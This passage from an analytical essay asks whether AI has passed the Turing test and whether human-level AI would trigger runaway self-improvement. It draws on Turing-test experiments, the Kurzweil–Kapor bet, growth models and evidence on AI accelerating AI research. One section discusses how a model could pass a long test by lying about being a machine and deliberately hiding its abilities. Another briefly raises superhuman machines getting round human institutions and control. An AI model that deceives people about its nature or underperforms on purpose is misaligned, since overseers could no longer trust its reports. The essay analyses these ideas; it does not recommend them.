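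When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some wrote that they could "just tell". When their verdicts were correct, judges cited how directly the witness handled questions and what the witness didn't know. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

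Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would judge well. The students did better than the Prolific judges, perhaps because they could ask about local slang and where to eat on campus. But they also did better with nearly every kind of question, so shared surroundings may not fully explain the difference.

### Fifteen minutes

Critics could reasonably object that four or five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

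Both models passed again, which is good evidence that the first result did not depend on rushing the judges, but time may still make a difference. LLaMa's overall figure was 56% in both experiments, but the first included students, who were harder to fool, while the second used only judges from Prolific. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's figure fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell by ten points. Chance could explain LLaMa's drop, though judges in the first experiment had also done better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer.

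### Tests that machines failed

Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests of older language models had identified the machine more than 90% of the time. One of these tests used GPT-4-Turbo, followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit. In another, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. The philosopher Restrepo Echavarría, who ran that test, concluded in 2025 that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, replied that ten games are too few to show this.

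Who is right depends on what counts as failing. Judges who were only guessing would get nine or ten games out of ten right about 1% of the time, so these judges were almost certainly doing better than guessing. Turing's 1950 forecast set a lower bar for the machine, which was that judges would identify it no more than 70% of the time. Judges with a 70% success rate would still get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. Ten games are therefore enough to show that ChatGPT-4 was not a perfect imitation, but too few to show that it missed Turing's target.

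The largest collection of tests is more recent, though it mostly covers older models. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. Most of the six tasks were things like writing captions, naming the main colour of a picture or predicting where people look, so the total overstates how much the study tested conversation. An earlier manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the conversation task in detail. Judges read finished conversations between two people, two programs or one of each, and said which speakers were human. They recognised 66% of the humans and 47% of the machines, an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The programs included GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta.

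Zhang and colleagues then let judges ask their own questions in a live three-party test, and the judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. Some of the difference arose because GPT-3.5 tended to answer awkward questions by saying it was an AI. The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B with its safeguards turned off. In 188 games of up to eight exchanges each, judges were sometimes wrong, but they did better as the number of exchanges grew.

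These experiments give some reason to expect that a long test will be harder for software to pass than a short one. People are poor at spotting a machine by reading a conversation and better when they can question the machine themselves, at least with those models. Expertise may also help, since 33 AI experts recognised machine-written text better than other judges did, though they were no better at recognising human-written text. Jones and Bergen found no benefit from knowing about language models, but they relied on ordinary participants' reports of their own knowledge and did not recruit experts.

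Software can sometimes tell whether a person or a machine is talking. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and tested it on single sentences. It recognised 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones. Human judges who had read whole conversations did as well at recognising people but worse at recognising machines. The classifier was less accurate on programs it had not seen in training. General chatbots seem to be much poorer judges. In an experiment that Agarwal (2026) describes in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

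### The terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a far more demanding test, which the Long Now Foundation, a group that encourages long-term thinking, would administer. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. The committee that runs the test consists of Kurzweil or his representative, Kapor or his, and a third member whom those two choose. It picks three judges and three human candidates whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three people), so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews.

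| | Jones and Bergen, main experiment | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Three people whom the committee selects |
| Candidates | One machine and one person in each game | One machine and three people |
| Time | Up to five minutes, with both chats at once | Two hours with each candidate |
| To pass | Judges do no better than chance at picking the human | Fool at least two judges, and match or beat at least two of the people in the ranking |

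At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a judge and a candidate would exchange about 175 messages in two hours, compared with eight in a typical five-minute conversation. The judge would have time to return to something the candidate said in the first ten minutes and check whether the story has changed.

The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. This applies to both judges and human candidates, so a judge may not run the replies through a classifier, and a human candidate may not ask a chatbot what to say. Candidates may lie and invent whole life stories, so the computer can make up a childhood, but it needs to keep the details consistent.

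A computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, and it meets the second condition if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

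The ranking is surprisingly hard to pass. If a computer imitated people so perfectly that every judge ranked the candidates at random, it would meet the second condition in 9 out of 16 cases, or 56% of the time. The figure is above half because ties count in the computer's favour. If each judge names only the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the first condition adds no difficulty, because a computer that two judges rank last has already failed the second. A perfect imitation would then fail almost half of its trials, as would a typical human who secretly took the computer's place.

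Kurzweil and Kapor planned at least three trials in each session but did not specify how many the computer must pass. That number could decide the bet. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitation would pass at least one of three 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and all three only 18% of the time. The committee responsible for writing the detailed procedures could settle this before the trials begin.

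Kurzweil also has more than one chance, because he wins if a computer passes at any point before the end of 2029. He or another committee member may call for a session before the final one in 2029 if they can raise the money, though the foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions. A machine could also do better than a perfect imitation. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it competed with, and a program that kept this up for two hours would have much better odds than 56%.

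### How a better model could lose

A more capable model will not necessarily do better in the bet. The judges who identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten said they could tell because it responded more intelligently than the person did. Jones and Bergen's judges were often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Bergen says the models that passed did so by making mistakes as a person would. Turing had already suggested that a machine should get some of its arithmetic wrong on purpose, but a current model would have to hide many more abilities than arithmetic.

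In a five-minute test, software can pass as human by imitating someone uninterested who gives short answers. A judge with two hours can ask about tax law, knitting, the offside rule and organic chemistry. A real person knows one or two of these subjects well, has mistaken ideas about another and is bored by the rest. The software has to imitate a believable pattern of ignorance and stay consistent when the judge rephrases a question an hour later. It must also avoid seeming too patient, because most people would be getting irritable after ninety minutes of questions from a stranger.

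All of this requires a good model of one particular person's limits, not more knowledge. The gap between the plain and persona prompts suggests that models in 2025 were not good at working out for themselves what to hide. A team preparing for the bet could write a much longer prompt than Jones and Bergen did, or train a model specially. Companies have little commercial reason to do that, since their customers want correct answers. The entrant would also have to spend hours lying about being a machine, and a model trained to admit it is an AI would lose as soon as someone asked.

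The human candidates are also unpredictable. They must respond in as human a way as possible, but an educated person who writes careful paragraphs may now remind judges of a chatbot. Kapor's chances may be best if all three humans are lively, ill-informed and bad at spelling.

### Current forecasts

The 85% chance that Kurzweil wins, from Barnett's Metaculus question, dates from October 2025. Metaculus also has a more general question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The combined estimate of 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

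These numbers are not very consistent. If 10 May 2029 is the median date, the forecasters gave a machine only slightly more than an even chance of passing a long test by the end of 2029. The test in the bet could be easier to pass, because the committee need not appoint experts as judges and Kurzweil may get several sessions. Different people also answered the two questions. Even so, 85% is hard to justify if the machine merely equals people, unless the committee accepts one successful trial out of three or Kurzweil arranges extra sessions. Forecasters who give that figure may expect a machine that seems more human than people do, or may not have worked through the ranking rule.

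Both forecasts are also more than a year old. Models have since improved greatly in other respects, but for the reasons above, that does not necessarily raise the odds. The most useful new evidence would be an early session of the bet, for which its sponsor would have to hold a few days of interviews and pay six people.

### What a pass shows

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks there is no single Turing test, so people who argue about whether language models have passed it mean different tests. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In the first, an ordinary person chats with the program and either can't tell it from a human or isn't trying to. In the second, an expert looks for abilities the program lacks. Models pass the first kind of test every day and, in Rapaport's view, fail the second. He adds that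 people now act as judges without noticing, for example when they accept the AI-written answer at the top of a Google search the way they would accept one from a knowledgeable person.

Jones and Bergen's experiment lies between these two. The judges knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, but most did so by making small talk. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how humanlike a program seems, and not directly how intelligent it is. They don't accept that the models won by simple tricks alone, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

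The win rates suggest that passing as human depends heavily on conversational style. The persona prompt, a page of instructions about slang, raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without making the model twice as intelligent. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions, so a test that scores them equally is not measuring intelligence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, too, a model's ability to pass as human had very little to do with its scores on standard measures of performance.

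Turing thought that a pass would be strong evidence of thought, since a judge could ask about almost anything. That reasoning still holds, but only if judges ask wide-ranging questions. A short test in which 12% of games touch on knowledge or reasoning gives only weak evidence of thought. Setting models problems to solve gives better evidence that they can reason. The bet would test both manner and intellect if its judges used their two hours well.

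A deeper objection is that even a flawless performance would not show understanding. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room, using a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones that came in. His replies would make sense to a Chinese speaker outside, but he would understand none of the conversation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation. He argued that it could pass the test by looking up answers, without thinking.

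The length of the test matters to Block's example. If a judge could choose from only a hundred sensible remarks at each turn, a machine would need to store 10⁸ sequences to cover four of the judge's remarks. To cover 88, about half of the messages in a two-hour conversation, it would need 10¹⁷⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A long test therefore rules out a machine that only looks up stored replies, though a very short test does not quite do so. A long test doesn't answer Searle's objection, because he can follow his rulebook for any length of time.

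The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would extend the test to a lifetime. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (University of Southampton, 2025), he argues that if nobody could tell a machine's abilities from a person's over a lifetime, we would have about as much evidence that it has a mind as we have that other people do. By that standard, the difference between a five-minute test and a two-hour one hardly matters. Harnad does not think passing even a lifetime-long test would explain why a thinking thing feels anything, and he reads Turing as having openly conceded this.

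Others would stop measuring machines against people. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by a group of roboticists at Brown University, argues that a machine can produce a sonnet without being intelligent, and its title is a reminder that an animal can be intelligent without producing one. In August 2026 *Science* published a proposal for "the next Turing tests" by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues. One of them is a member of CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, which summarises the proposal in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). Evaluators would ask whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use is good for society overall.

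That would be a more useful way to decide whether a hospital should buy a system, but it makes it harder to predict a date for human-level AI. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues reject the idea that AI progresses along a single scale with human level at one point on it. If they are right, no single year will mark the arrival of human-level AI, because machines will surpass people at different tasks in different years, as they already have with arithmetic, chess and brief conversation. Forecasters would then have to say which tasks they mean.

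Rapaport agrees that the test cannot settle what intelligence is, but he thinks Turing was right that this matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. Trusting a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not the machine is intelligent. His point is a good one about how people should treat chatbots, but it helps less with the Singularity, which depends on whether a machine can design a better machine. Treating a machine as intelligent will not improve its ability to do that.

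### OpenAI's "AGI era"

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI presented its new model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the era of AGI, or roughly human-level AI, which is a much larger claim than fluent conversation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as expecting people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said.

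Independent researchers and the makers of some of the benchmarks disagreed. They told Live Science that the model's record scores owed much to heavily optimised prompts and did not demonstrate general intelligence. Outside evaluators also complained that OpenAI's testing was too opaque for others to judge how reliable the model is.

The dispute over prompts resembles the one over Jones and Bergen's persona. A score reached with a carefully tuned prompt shows that the model can do the task, so critics who dismiss it entirely go too far. But a person who is good at a job can usually work out what it requires without a specialist's instructions. If a model needs that help with each new kind of task, some of the general intelligence still belongs to whoever writes the prompts.

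Brockman's claim is about the first step in Nielsen's chain, machines as intelligent as a person. Passing as human in a chat with a stranger is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. His claim is also partly a forecast of what people will say later. Turing made a similar forecast in 1950, when he expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. Brockman, the president of OpenAI, still could not do so 26 years after that deadline.

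## Would human-level machines set off runaway improvement?

Even if Brockman is right and GPT-6 Astra or a model soon after it can do the intellectual work of a person, a Singularity would require the next step in Nielsen's chain, rapid self-improvement. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give that step almost any probability. He wrote in 2011, when no machine could do AI research. Some now can, so researchers have begun to measure how fast these machines are improving at it and how much they speed it up.

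### The premises of Good's argument

I. J. Good needed only a few sentences in 1965 to argue for an intelligence explosion. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People build a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. A more intelligent machine is also better at designing machines.
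4. Later improvements don't become so small or so slow that the process peters out.
5. Designing a better machine takes little besides intelligence, or the machines can get whatever else it takes quickly enough.

Good stated the first two and left the others implicit. He also assumed a more capable starting machine than the argument needs. A machine that equals a competent AI researcher could set off the same process, because its owner could run thousands of copies of it day and night.

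In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts the third premise. He argues that a machine could be good at a task but bad at improving its ability at it. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be useless at writing chess programs. Walsh also thinks people confuse intelligence with speed, and argues that a dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still not play chess.

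These are good points about the machines of 2016, but they apply less well to language models. A model that answers questions can also write the code that trains its successor, and developers have a strong incentive to make it good at that. The fourth and fifth premises, which both concern quantities, are now more controversial.

### A model with one unknown

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers. Assume that machines now do all the research on improving it, and that

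dA/dt = g·A^(1+k)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of g·A^k. Two effects compete in the exponent k. Better software does more research, which speeds up progress, while the remaining problems get harder, which slows it down. If the extra research outruns the extra difficulty, k is positive and growth accelerates. If the difficulty wins, k is negative and growth slows. The solution is

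A = (1 − kgt)^(−1/k)

or the ordinary exponential e^(gt) when k is zero. The table starts with A = 1 and g = 1 per year.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0 | k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 1 year | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| A after 3 years | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| A after 4 years | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| A after 5 years | Infinite | 148 | 32 |
| Growth rate after 5 years | Infinite | 1 per year | 0.5 per year |
| Years until A reaches a million | 4.7 | 13.8 | 74 |

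With k = 0.2, the bracket in the solution reaches zero after 1/(kg) = 5 years, and A goes to infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Kurzweil's exponential curves never produce. With k = 0, the growth rate stays constant. With k = −0.2, the growth rate falls by half in five years, though the software still becomes 32 times better in that time.

After one year, the three cases differ by less than a quarter, which is smaller than the error in any real measurement of AI progress. Early data would therefore do little to settle a small disagreement about k, even though it leads to completely different forecasts.

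Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital currency, argued in 2011 that computers can help to improve computers and that growth may look exponential or faster for a time, but that all such curves eventually turn into S-curves. The number of particles within reach limits how much information anyone can process. Even if a civilisation spread outwards at the speed of light, the number of particles it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, as the volume of a sphere does, and so could not keep up with exponential growth indefinitely.

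Szabo is right that the curve must bend, but that doesn't establish where. If the model held until A reached a million and growth then stopped, the k = 0.2 case would still produce a millionfold improvement in less than five years. The model's eventual failure would matter little to people living through that change.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence for a negative k comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years. Allen's complexity brake was a similar claim about neuroscience, but Bloom and his colleagues had data on many fields.

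Their figure for chips actually supports the case for an explosion. Density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If chips had been designing themselves, and denser chips had done proportionally more research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

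Economists call this ratio the returns to research. Write r for the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If a doubling of A also doubles the rate of research, then

k = 1 − 1/r

so k is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. Forethought, the research organisation that published Ord's essay on timelines, has estimated r for AI software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked in 2025 at how fast algorithms had improved as research effort grew, and later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a central value of 1.2.

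| Returns to research | r | k | Outcome if g = 1 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | About 5 | 0.8 | Infinite after 15 months |
| AI software, Forethought's high value | 3.6 | 0.72 | Infinite after 17 months |
| AI software, central value | 1.2 | 0.17 | Infinite after 6 years |
| AI software, low value | 0.4 | −1.5 | Growth rate halves in 8 months |
| Whole US economy | About 0.3 | About −2 | Growth rate halves in 6 months |

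Forethought's range covers nearly all the views of optimists and sceptics, and its centre is barely above the threshold. Davidson and Houlden built a fuller model, in which returns fall as software approaches its limits. Assuming that AI fully automates AI research, they estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They are forecasting a very fast period that ends, a more modest claim than Good's.

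More recent data hasn't settled the sign of k. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising cost doesn't prove that k is negative, as the example of chips shows. But it does mean that part of the recent progress came from higher spending, which companies can't keep multiplying for long.

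The philosopher David Thorstad gives another argument for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

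How much that matters depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no natural unit, so its growth may look sublinear only because of the scale chosen. The model avoids this problem by measuring A in research done, but then someone has to find out how much research a machine does.

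### Computers and experiments

If AI did 80% of the work in a research project instantly, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before. The project would run five times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's share of the work would speed it up. Robin Hanson makes the general point in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even a huge gain in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little, and that repeating the gain helps less each time. But he thought another sudden jump in economic growth might be near, because machines that replaced human labour would improve an input to almost everything.

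François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, applied a similar argument to minds in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and other people, so a single clever machine could not redesign intelligence by itself, just as a single clever person could not. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries include better instruments and methods. Its funding and number of researchers have grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear, because both coordination and the problems get harder.

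Chollet's argument is much stronger against the lone laboratory machine that Good suggests than against what AI companies are building. A company running a million copies of a model, all able to read the same papers and share notes, has something closer to Chollet's civilisation than to his isolated brain. Those copies would still need to coordinate, and Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in a piece that Smith published that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

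The main bottleneck in AI research is probably computing power for experiments. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a training method works, and a company that automated its researchers would still have the same number of chips. Suppose that, with chips fixed, doubling the researchers' work increases useful research by only 41% (a factor of √2) instead of doubling it. With Forethought's central value of r, k then falls from 0.17 to −0.33, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

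There are two ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so software progress loosens the limit that chips are supposed to place on it. Researchers can also choose better experiments. *You can't skip exploration* divides the pace of research into throughput (how many experiments researchers run), how much general insight they draw from each experiment, and how well they choose them. A shortage of chips limits throughput, but a machine with excellent judgment could still learn twice as much from each hour of computing.

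### Machines that choose experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in October. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. In each run, the model under test plays the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets the results but writes no experiment code. A second model, the same in every run, acts as the Coder and carries out the Researcher's instructions on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

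Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each problem under the same conditions, with the same Coder, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs half the computing to reach the same score gets a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between problems. The average cost of a run was $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every three months, a rate that would increase it 16-fold in a year.

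That is the steepest trend in this debate, and it bears directly on the shortage of chips. But the same experiments also found a much flatter trend in the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', regardless of how long they took. That measure doubled every 14.6 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, with no sign of acceleration. On these problems, models have become far quicker at matching a good human's final result but only gradually better at surpassing it, which an intelligence explosion would require them to do repeatedly.

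Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions by how original they were. It labelled most of the better ones "composed", meaning that they combined published methods in a new way. It labelled none "invented", meaning that they had a component that didn't exist in the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs and found no inventions. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% were composed, 20% only tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something that works.

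Two other results suggest that the multiplier overstates how much the models would help in a real laboratory. The problems came with a fast and accurate score, which researchers at the frontier rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems chance could explain the drop. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human attempts, the experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

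TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, since Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. Models seem to be weaker at choosing them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, they estimate that people agreed 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

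Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better judgment alone sustains runaway progress. Doing so raised the probability of such a singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the three-month doubling would also hold for experiments that run on thousands of chips and have no clean score, which nobody has tested.

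### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times human experts on a large set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

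Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon was about five hours in January 2026. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and she predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The next leading model, released two and a half months after its predecessor, scored about 12 hours. She warned that the confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model.

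METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length has doubled three times in about a year.

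The trend appears solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses it, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "a working week" might mean two days or more than two weeks.

A positive k could explain why the doubling time fell from seven months to four. But companies also spent much more on chips in this period and found new ways to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. METR's chart can't show how much each of these contributed.

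Models still do poorly on some of the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review on two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is its own staff's job, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Szabo expected something like this in 2011. He argued that machine learning can only be as good as the simulation it is trained in, so progress would be quick in fields that a computer can simulate and slow in the others.

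*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a very large gap between how AI models perform on tests and in ordinary work. Naam compared forecasts from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their staff use AI. For September 2026, the trend implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks lasting 26.7 hours. For real work, his central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes and his estimate from Google's was about 9 minutes, so the forecast was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

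Some of that gap probably comes from the requests more than the models. Employees give vague instructions, change their minds and ask for things that can't be done, whereas a test has a clear goal and a known solution. Naam considers the objection about impossible tasks and still holds to his conclusion. He is right that performance on real requests is what matters for runaway improvement, because an AI that does research will have to handle unclear goals and problems that may have no solution. But a model with a low success rate at 12 minutes could still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher can run several attempts at once and immediately see which have failed.

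### Has AI sped up AI research?

Researchers can also check, without tests, whether a company that uses AI heavily now improves its models faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this. Its staff studied internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

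If that is right, progress at Anthropic would be running at about 1.2 times its old pace even without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. However, the estimate that the pace has doubled is uncertain. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check it either. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

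Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stresses that METR's staff saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. A doubling in speed is too little evidence for that forecast. The model above begins when machines do all the research, while at Anthropic people still do part of it. As AI takes over more of the work, the pace rises whatever the sign of k. If AI took over half of the work and did it instantly, the pace would double once and then stay constant. We would have to see the pace keep rising after machines had taken over nearly all the work to learn whether the process feeds on itself.

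OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company doesn't expect overall progress to increase as much, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

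The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the remaining gap to close suddenly. Smith quotes his comparison with mathematics, in which models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. Patel thinks AI research is similar in that answers can be checked, there are many easy gains for anyone persistent enough, and knowing several neighbouring fields helps.

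The comparison with mathematics is good for the part of AI research that TasteVal covers, where a score comes back within minutes, but weaker for deciding what to build next, where a score may take months and a large share of a company's chips. Mathematicians can also check a proof without training anything, so mathematics never ran into the shortage of chips that matters most here. Patel's argument does show that a model's current weakness is little reassurance, since nobody who saw those sums in 2023 would have predicted the prize.

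### From faster research to a faster economy

Even if the machines improve themselves quickly, the world will become unrecognisable only if people put them to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that to take decades. They distinguish inventing methods from building products, and both from the slow process in which firms, hospitals and courts change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. Law and caution slow adoption further wherever a mistake could kill someone.

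This argument is about the last step in Nielsen's chain. It gives little reason to doubt the step before it, since an AI company can adopt its own software right away. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about hospitals and still expect an intelligence explosion in a few data centres. It would then matter whether machines far more capable than people could get round the institutions that slow everyone else down. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of such systems, and they distrust the idea of superintelligence as a single quantity that can grow out of control.

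The Australian economist John Quiggin discussed the same step without mentioning intelligence in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's book, and again the next week in *Singularity draft review*, a draft review signed John Q (2005). He was unimpressed by most of the book but took Moore's law seriously. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Either computers will then do much the same things as before at almost no cost, or they will take over more and more of the economy, as they had already done with photography and music.

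Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 1,000. With an elasticity of 1, people buy 1,000 times as much, and computing keeps the same share of spending. With an elasticity of 1.2, they buy about 4,000 times as much and spend four times as much. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy 250 times as much, and spending falls to a quarter.

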